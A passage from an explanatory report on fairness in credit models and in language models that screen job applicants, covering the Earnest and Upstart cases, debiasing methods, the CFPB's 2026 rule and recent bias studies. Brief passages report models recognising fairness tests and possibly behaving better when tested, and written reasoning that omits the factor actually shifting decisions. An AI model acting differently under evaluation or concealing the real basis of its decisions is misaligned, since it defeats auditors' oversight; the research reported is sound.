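| Count each applicant as 80% one group and 20% the other | 57.2% | 72.8% | 15.6 points | 0.79 |

Assigning each applicant to the more likely group exaggerates the gap, because the applicants labelled black all live in the area with fewer approvals. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understates it, because this method treats black and white neighbours as identical and misses the ten-point difference between them. A lender could check its estimates against the race that mortgage applicants report, but these applicants are not typical of all borrowers.

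The better remedy is to collect the data. In the law firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the lender, its critics and the monitor jointly asked regulators and legislators to consider extending public, mortgage-style reporting to all credit products, including personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans.

### Earnest and the school default rate

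In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The main allegation about data concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest used this rate in its score for refinancing student loans until September 2017. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates.

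Suppose two graduates earn the same salary and have never missed a payment, but 4% of borrowers from the first graduate's college default, compared with 14% from the second's. The second graduate loses points because of other borrowers' defaults. If black and Hispanic graduates more often attended colleges with high default rates, they would lose points more often as a group. The attorney general alleged that black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised, in both approvals and loan terms, but gave no figures for the gap.

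People chose the inputs and weights of this scorecard by hand, although the announcement describes the case as one about artificial intelligence. Earnest may have adopted machine learning later, which would have created a risk of copying biased decisions. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, staff could override the refinancing score without a written policy on when to do so. For instance, they might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, they discussed one another's biases. According to the attorney general, Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

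Applicants were unlikely to discover the problem themselves. A lender must give specific reasons when it refuses a loan, but Earnest's staff had to pick them from a menu that sometimes lacked some of the educational inputs. If the true reason was missing, they chose another. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor holders of a green card (the US permanent residence permit).

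Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the default rate or a school's rank in any model. It must test its models every year, keep records of each decision for four years and use models that staff can interpret.

It is less clear whether the default rate was a "proxy" in the legal sense. Relman Colfax explain that lawyers often reserve the term "close proxy" for an input that predicts default solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. Using one counts as disparate treatment, just as using the attribute itself would. A college's default rate probably also reflects factors that matter to a lender, such as graduates' earnings, so it fits better under disparate impact, which the attorney general alleged. The distinction affects the remedy, because a lender has to remove a close proxy but can keep a useful predictor with unequal effects unless a fairer alternative would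 serve as well.

### How lenders search for an alternative

Such alternatives often exist, because many different models can predict default about equally well. Inputs overlap. Savings, income and payment history all carry some of the same information, so a developer can remove one and recover much of the lost accuracy from the others. But two models with the same accuracy may refuse different people, and one of them may refuse fewer people from a protected group. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. A search for one usually runs as follows:

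1. Calculate each group's impact ratio under the current model.
2. Train many variants of the model.
3. Measure every variant's accuracy and impact ratios on people whose records played no part in its training.
4. Discard the variants that lose too much accuracy or create a new disparity for another group, and choose the one with the smallest disparity from those that remain.

The simplest way to produce variants is to drop one or more inputs, but this can harm applicants. If a model no longer uses data on rent payments, for example, an applicant with no other credit history loses their only evidence of reliability. For this reason, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, argue that developers should begin with all potentially relevant inputs. Their argument is mathematical and does not show how often dropping inputs does harm in practice,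 so a lender has to test each combination.

Developers can also build the goal into the training itself. An ordinary program minimises the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. With a disparity penalty, it minimises

loss + λ × disparity,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the developer cares about the disparity. In the invented example below, disparity is the difference between two groups' approval rates, and the program keeps the model with the lowest total.

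| Model | Loss | Disparity | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.12 | **0.300** | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.302 | 0.06 | 0.302 | **0.308** | 0.332 |
| C | 0.315 | 0.02 | 0.315 | 0.317 | **0.325** |

Without a penalty, the program selects model A. With a small penalty, it selects B, which halves the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy. It selects C only with a larger penalty, because removing the last four points of disparity reduces accuracy far more than removing the first six. Running the program with several values of λ shows the developer how much each reduction in disparity would lower accuracy.

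Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's scores. The first model is trained to predict default accurately and is penalized when the adversary predicts the group correctly. Training alternates between the two models until the adversary does little better than chance, at which point the scores carry little information about the group.

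Both methods need data on each applicant's group during training, as the reweighing of Amsterdam's welfare files did, although the finished model does not use that data. Lenders outside the mortgage market have only estimates of each applicant's group to train on. A program that uses BISG probabilities reduces the estimated gap, but the true gap may shrink by less.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

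A lender could keep its model and change only the approval threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes setting a different threshold for each group so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. If a threshold of 650 approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in Group A but only 65% of those in Group B, the lender lowers Group B's threshold until it also approves 80% of them. This requires no retraining and works even if the lender does not know how the score is calculated.

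In American lending, setting a separate cut-off for each group risks being disparate treatment, because applicants with the same score would get different decisions depending on their group. Using a fairness penalty during training avoids this, because the finished model applies one formula and one cut-off to everybody. Separate cut-offs also require the lender to know each applicant's ethnicity when it decides. If the lender used BISG, which estimates ethnicity from surname and address, a black applicant whose details suggested they were white would face the stricter cut-off.

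ECOA allows one exception, the special purpose credit programme, which lets a lender offer credit to a disadvantaged group that would otherwise be refused or pay more. Upstart, the lender that Relman Colfax reviewed, proposed such a programme, which would use applicants' neighbourhoods to help decide who was offered lower interest rates. Relman Colfax and Upstart's critics declined to help design or endorse it.

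### The Upstart monitorship

The Upstart review is a rare public account of a search for fairer alternatives to a credit model already in use. Upstart runs a platform on which banks and investors fund consumer loans, and its machine learning model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that lenders' use of education data could penalise graduates of historically black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results.

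Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and begun grouping them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to a single racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for colleges generally. This removes the average income difference between the two kinds of college but keeps the differences within each kind.

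The monitor, Relman Colfax, looked for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter test than the four-fifths rule, and the gap was statistically significant. Only the gap for black applicants met both conditions. Women and, in some periods, Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios stayed above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants were offered somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the threshold the monitor had set for a gap that mattered. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) describes this as a finding of no disparities in pricing.

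The monitor's team tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. Most variants were too inaccurate or did not improve the impact ratios, but two stood out. The error in the first row is based on Upstart's confidential measure of accuracy.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
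| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Missed more defaulters, wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers |

Both models improved the impact ratios for black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its partners would have borne the cost. The profit figures were calculated as if the current model's predictions were exactly right. They probably overstate the loss, because all three models had predicted more defaults among earlier borrowers than occurred. Nobody knows whether the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid, which is the same gap as in the Dutch welfare files.

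#### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Under the old wording of the official commentary on Regulation B, a practice could be illegal if a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by fairer means. No court had decided what that required of a credit model. Relman Colfax reasoned that a model's accuracy always varies with the sample of borrowers. The firm divided the data into five parts, left out each part in turn for testing and estimated that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It argued that Upstart had accepted any performance in that range when it adopted its model, so Upstart should also accept an alternative whose average error falls within the range. Model 2's average error was within the range, but Model 4's was outside it.

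Upstart compared the two models directly on the same borrowers. The invented figures below show why the methods can disagree.

| Prediction error | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 125 | 75 | 115 | 85 | 100 |
| Alternative | 105 | 130 | 80 | 120 | 90 | 105 |

The alternative model is worse than the current one in every part, by a consistent 5 points. Its 105 still lies well within the monitor's range because the current model's average is uncertain by about 9 points. Some parts contain borrowers who are harder to predict, but this affects both models alike, so comparing them directly cancels it out.

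Upstart has the better statistical argument. The monitor's range measures how much the samples vary, which is a poor guide to whether one model is worse than another. The range is also wider when a lender's model is noisy, so more alternatives can fall within it. The monitor calculated that with 15 test parts, which Upstart used as a minimum, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have fallen within it.

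The monitor has a stronger case that the difference, even if real, is too small to matter. Relman Colfax trained a current-style model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better in two of the five parts. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used data that included the later loans to choose which inputs to drop. It still suggests that much of a small advantage in accuracy can disappear when economic conditions change.

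The dispute lacked an agreed measure of how large a loss matters to the business. Some lenders tolerate a 5% deterioration in an accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and Relman Colfax suggests applying the same tolerance to a fairer alternative. Upstart normally wanted an improvement of at least 1 point before it replaced a model, which implies it would consider Model 2's 4.8 points significant. It argued that its investors are more sensitive to accuracy than an ordinary bank is. A limit on lost profit, set before the search began, would have been easier to defend than either side's statistical test.

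Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 never went into use. By the end of the monitorship in March 2024, the company had adopted nearly all the recommendations except the one on accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must be exactly as accurate as the current model, lenders will rarely adopt one, because developers tuned the current model to maximize accuracy, and elaborate testing would then be "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, using adversarial debiasing when an impact ratio falls below 0.80 and a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90, but the monitor did not verify this.

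### Disparities that a search can miss

A search finds only the disparities that its developers measure. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from young men, older men, young women and older women. It approves 70% of the young men and older women but 50% of the older men and young women. The approval rate is 60% for men, women, young people and older people, so the impact ratios for gender and age are both 1. Yet young women are approved at 0.71 times the rate of young men. Upstart's monitor tested each attribute separately and would not have detected a pattern like this.

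Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Five attributes with three values each define 1,023 groups, including those defined by only some of the attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that trains a model, finds the group the model treats most unequally and adds a rule limiting that disparity. The program repeats these steps until no group exceeds the limit, often with fewer than ten rules.

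One measure that Němeček and colleagues use multiplies a group's share of applicants by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. This stops a handful of chance refusals from dominating the search, but it also allows large gaps in small groups. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and has an approval rate of 30% when the overall rate is 60%, the result is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, which is within a limit of 0.01. They acknowledge that neglecting small groups is a weakness of the technical approach. No algorithm can make up for a lack of records, but a lender can reduce the problem by collecting more data on these groups.

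### The special rule for age

Age is the only one of the three protected attributes that an American credit score may use openly. A lender may include it in a scoring system that is statistically sound and derived from data on real borrowers, if the system does not count old age against an applicant. Applicants aged 62 or over, whom Regulation B defines as elderly, must receive at least as many points for age as the best-treated younger group, even if the lender's records would justify fewer.

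If a system gives 10 points to applicants under 35, 20 points to those from 35 to 49 and 30 points to those from 50 to 61, it must give at least 30 points to anyone older. The system can therefore lawfully penalize applicants for being young, but not for being over 61. A loan officer who decides without such a system may consider age only where it bears on another relevant factor, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

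Many ordinary credit inputs measure time, so they can act as proxies for age, which complicates the rule. Someone with a 45-year credit history, for example, must be over 60. Relman Colfax found that some of Upstart's inputs were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or over, but found no evidence that they were useful solely or largely for that reason. Lenders can limit the problem by capping such inputs. If a lender records every credit history longer than 20 years as 20 years, the model can still use this input to distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones, but not a 50-year-old from an 80-year-old. Upstart already capped inputs, and it made the practice a formal policy and tightened it on Relman Colfax's advice. Relman Colfax could test inputs only one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several into a proxy for age.

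### The end of the federal effects test

The legal pressure to look for fairer models came from disparate-impact liability, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The "effects test" in Regulation B dates back to 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its change that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In April 2026 it adopted the rule as proposed, with an effective date of 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

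CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) begins its case with the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected attributes, but it lacks the language about a practice's effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. The Court examines each statute separately and has never ruled on whether ECOA allows such claims. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, based the effects test solely on what congressional committees had written about the bill. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the change as a return to the statute, which it says earlier theories had stretched.

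Opponents rely on the same history. When Congress extended ECOA to race and age in 1976, the Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. It named *Griggs*, the Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact, as a guide. The CFPB accepts that a House report also supports this reading. NCLC adds that Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three previous administrations, had treated the law this way for 50 years.

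Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). One of its co-plaintiffs, BLDS, is a statistical firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that BLDS and another plaintiff sell fair-lending analysis and software, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

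The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the two sides will exchange arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The plaintiffs have strong evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, but most of it comes from outside the text of the statute, and the present Court gives such evidence less weight.

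Until a court decides otherwise, federal law on disparate impact depends on the kind of loan. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged. Mortgage lenders can therefore still face federal disparate-impact claims, but lenders offering credit cards, car loans or personal loans like those on Upstart's platform generally cannot. The CFPB rule still bans disparate treatment, including the use of close proxies. It also restricts special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders, especially those based on race or sex, so these lenders have much less legal scope to treat groups differently in order to help them.

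State law now matters more. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the use of school default rates broke ECOA and was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The CFPB's rule undermines the ECOA claim but not the state-law claim.

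## Language models that rank job applicants

An employer that uses a large language model to sort job applications did not choose the text from which the model learned. Developers train these models on billions of words, many of them from the internet. The employer supplies only a prompt, which might contain a job description, some résumés and an instruction to score or rank them. It therefore has less control than a bank that can examine the loan records behind its credit model and remove an input that works against one group.

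Many résumés do not state the applicant's ethnicity, gender or age, but names and graduation dates act as proxies for them. A college, a student society or a choice of adjective can also be a proxy.

### What a model learns from general text

A language model learns to predict the next word, so it picks up associations between words, including stereotypes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined 3,495 occupations and other social categories in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The more strongly the model linked a category with men, the more strongly it linked that category with old age (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). Across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women also appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at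 work.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. This second stage can weaken a stereotype or bias the model in the opposite direction. An employer usually doesn't see the training data from either stage.

Employers can use a trained language model in two ways. An embedding model turns the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, and the software ranks the résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description. A chat model produces a written answer from the application, such as a score, a ranking, or a yes or no.

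### The paired test

Researchers test for bias by giving a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in a detail that signals the applicant's age, ethnicity or gender, such as the name. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an American experiment from 2004, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to fourteen language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, accepting only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the black-named candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

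With enough pairs, a test like this can prove that a name changes a particular model's answers to a particular prompt, but not that the model responds to ethnicity alone, since a name can also suggest income or citizenship. The model may also fail to infer the intended ethnicity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four models to identify the ethnicity behind their test résumés. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

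A paired test also misses bias that arises from real differences between applicants. A model that marks down career breaks will still treat two identical résumés alike and pass the test, even though more women than men take time out to raise children.

### Early results favoured white and male names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The researchers added names to the résumés, selected the 10% most similar to each job description and compared how often each group was selected. Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and those with black names in 8.6%. Male names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and female names in 11.1%. Résumés with white male names were selected more often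 than those with black male names in every test.

These percentages count how often one group was ahead, not by how much, so they do not mean that 85% of the selected candidates were white. The result also depended on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, the researchers had picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the black names. When they used equally common names, black names led in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Part of the apparent preference for white candidates was therefore a preference for more common names. That preference would still disadvantage real black applicants, whose names tend to be rarer.

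### Age and gender in generated résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. They asked it to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé may therefore start from a weaker template.

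The researchers then had the model score nearly 40,000 generated résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but among young applicants, women outscored men.

The older applicants' résumés in this second experiment had different contents, so it was not a paired test, and the model may have rewarded the experience it had given them rather than age itself. To isolate age, a researcher would have to change the dates and keep the experience the same. There is less evidence on age than on ethnicity and gender, although a review of field experiments, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that human employers discriminate against older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

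### Why anti-bias instructions fail in realistic prompts

An employer can tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on several commercial and open models, using real résumés from information technology. The instructions ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, they kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

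The researchers then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The bias disappeared in these three models when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but it came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

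The gap remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases were probably not the main cause of the preference.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a model in effect scores every résumé, the scores follow a bell curve, and having a name from one group raises a résumé's score by a fifth of a standard deviation. The table shows how the effect of this same small advantage changes as the employer becomes more selective.

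| Other candidates interviewed | Favoured group interviewed | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 points | 0.99 |
| 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 0.86 |
| 9.7% | 13.6% | 3.9 points | 0.71 |

If a prompt leads the model to accept nearly every applicant, a test will barely detect an advantage for one group. The same advantage breaks the four-fifths rule once the employer interviews only about one candidate in ten. Adding a company description to the prompt may change how strict the model is, what it looks for, or both. Telling the model to ignore ethnicity does not remove the information it has picked up from the applicant's name, and that information can still affect the answer.

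Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned ethnicity or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

### Tests from 2026

Gao and colleagues gave the same prompt to models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. The table shows the gaps for five of the models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean an advantage for white or male candidates, and negative numbers mean an advantage for black or female candidates.

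| Model | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Among the newer models, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points in favour of black candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, at 5.80 points in favour of women. Neither gap was statistically significant for GPT-5.4-mini.

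Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested for 36 differences between groups, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, black and white applicants' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, on an average rate of 56%. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, about as much as any name did.

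Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models could detect that they were being tested. When models ranked four applications that were identical except for the names and were then asked the purpose of the request, they described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that detects a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so the researchers also spread the names across applications of varying quality. Without being asked, the models identified these disguised requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant bias.

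Keita and colleagues found a consistent gap against women, but in salary estimates and mostly in older models. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral what each candidate should earn. Every model gave men higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

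The men's and women's résumés in this test also differed in wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate the effects of gender and wording, the researchers swapped names and wording on 300 résumés. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only half. In those cases, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may not be bias, since an employer could have good reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

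### Why the results point in different directions

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo preferred white men, while later models showed small or opposite gaps. They used the same prompt and names for every model, so the change must come from the models. They suspect that the second stage of training caused it, but could not confirm this without access to the companies' training data.

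Bias also depends on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 selected women for callbacks more often than men, while the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies may have used different versions, but one model could plausibly do both, because selecting candidates and estimating salaries draw on different patterns in the training text. An employer that checks only its shortlisting for bias could miss bias in its pay offers.

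Some of the remaining difference between the studies' results comes from how realistic their prompts were. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without a company description, so their result does not show that the same models would pass Karvonen and Marks's harder test. Naming a company is not enough to explain the larger gaps, since Gao and colleagues named real employers in their prompts and found no ethnic gap above about 3 points.

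*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue used to indicate a group. Results from India are also mixed. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

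GPT-3.5-turbo preferred white men, as did the embedding models from 2024 with typical names, but the evidence does not support the common claim that language models generally do. Newer chat models mostly show no gap or discriminate in favor of black and female candidates when they decide whom to interview.

### Hiding names

Software can delete names, titles and pronouns before the model reads a résumé, but other clues remain. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, where the name line had a measurable effect, removing it would still have left between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gap, because the wording accounted for that share. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words such as "repaired" and "competed".

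Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models show racial bias when only a college hints at an applicant's race. They took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mainly white one, such as Georgetown. When the prompt included Meta's company description, the models favoured candidates from the black colleges. An employer could also delete colleges from résumés, but would lose information that may be relevant to the job.

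An employer also has to hide the names of all applicants or none. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with copies that had the names removed, and found that some models scored the named ones lower and others scored them higher. If the software failed to remove some names, the applicants whose names remained could gain or lose points for that reason alone.

### Training the model on balanced examples

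Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To reduce bias, a developer could collect pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, give both the same correct answer and adjust the model until its answers match. Unlike Amsterdam's reweighing of its welfare files, this method would not require the developer to trust past decisions about real people.

The evidence that further training can reduce bias is indirect. Wilson and Caliskan's three embedding models were all built from Mistral-7B but had different biases after further training. Only one ever preferred black names, and only one of the others ever preferred female names. Further training can therefore change a bias, though nobody designed it to do so in these models. An earlier OpenAI model gave white names a 2.12-point advantage, GPT-4o-mini gave black names a 0.61-point advantage, and the later GPT-5.4-mini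 showed no significant gap. If training caused these changes, it first overshot, as Amsterdam's correction may have done. Karvonen and Marks think targeted fine-tuning might eventually reduce some of the bias they found, but they did not test it. A developer who tried it would have to test the model on company descriptions and job types that were not in the training examples.

### Removing the attribute inside the model

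Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers, h. They fed the models short invented scenarios, averaged these lists separately for black and white people, and subtracted one average from the other. They then rescaled the difference to get a direction v, of length 1, that encodes ethnicity. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

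The simplest edit removes whatever part of h lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

This example uses lists of two numbers, though real ones have thousands. If h = (5, 10) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Subtracting 11v from h gives h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). Since h′·v = 0, this direction no longer gives later layers any information about the attribute.

This edit worked in some models but badly damaged Gemma-3, which stopped giving usable answers. Zero may be far from any value the model normally encounters. If black candidates average 12 along v and white candidates 8, for example, setting everyone to zero is a drastic change. Karvonen and Marks therefore moved everyone to the midpoint between the groups, b, which is 10 in this case:

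h′ = h − (h·v − b)v.

The example then becomes (4.4, 9.2), which is much closer to the original. The model still treats all candidates alike along this direction, but it can handle these values.

Applying the edit at every layer reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1. The edit also reduced the bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using other text. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

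Of the remedies with measured results, this one worked best under realistic prompts. But it requires access to the model's internals, which employers do not have when they rent a commercial model such as Claude or GPT. The experiment covered only black and white candidates and two genders. Age would need a separate direction, and that direction might be harder to remove because the model must still assess experience, which is closely tied to age.

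### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations, and only 21% of companies in a 2024 survey rejected applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues showed 528 Americans a job description and five male candidates, and gave them four minutes to choose three to interview. Two white candidates and two from one other ethnic group had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system.

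The researchers controlled how biased the recommendations were. They based the moderate level of bias on the behaviour of the three embedding models from the 2024 study. At the severe level, the recommended candidates came from only one group. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
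|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. Participants resisted severely biased recommendations slightly more. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor quality followed them to some extent.

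The experiment probably overstates how closely professional recruiters would follow a biased system's advice. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody got or lost a job. The four main candidates were also about equally good, so following the advice was a reasonable way to choose between them. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce the bias of such systems. But even an experienced recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time cannot easily notice a bias that shows up only across hundreds of them.

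Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between ethnicity and status before choosing candidates. They were up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose against stereotypes, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Recruiters could also record their own choices before seeing the model's, which would at least show how often the recommendation changed their minds.

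### Do name tests exaggerate the harm?

A sceptic can point out that names rarely change a model's answer. Even GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the clearest bias against black applicants, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, and names barely affected the newest models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment. Real applicants differ widely in skill and experience, so a test in which only the name differs could make a trivial influence look important.

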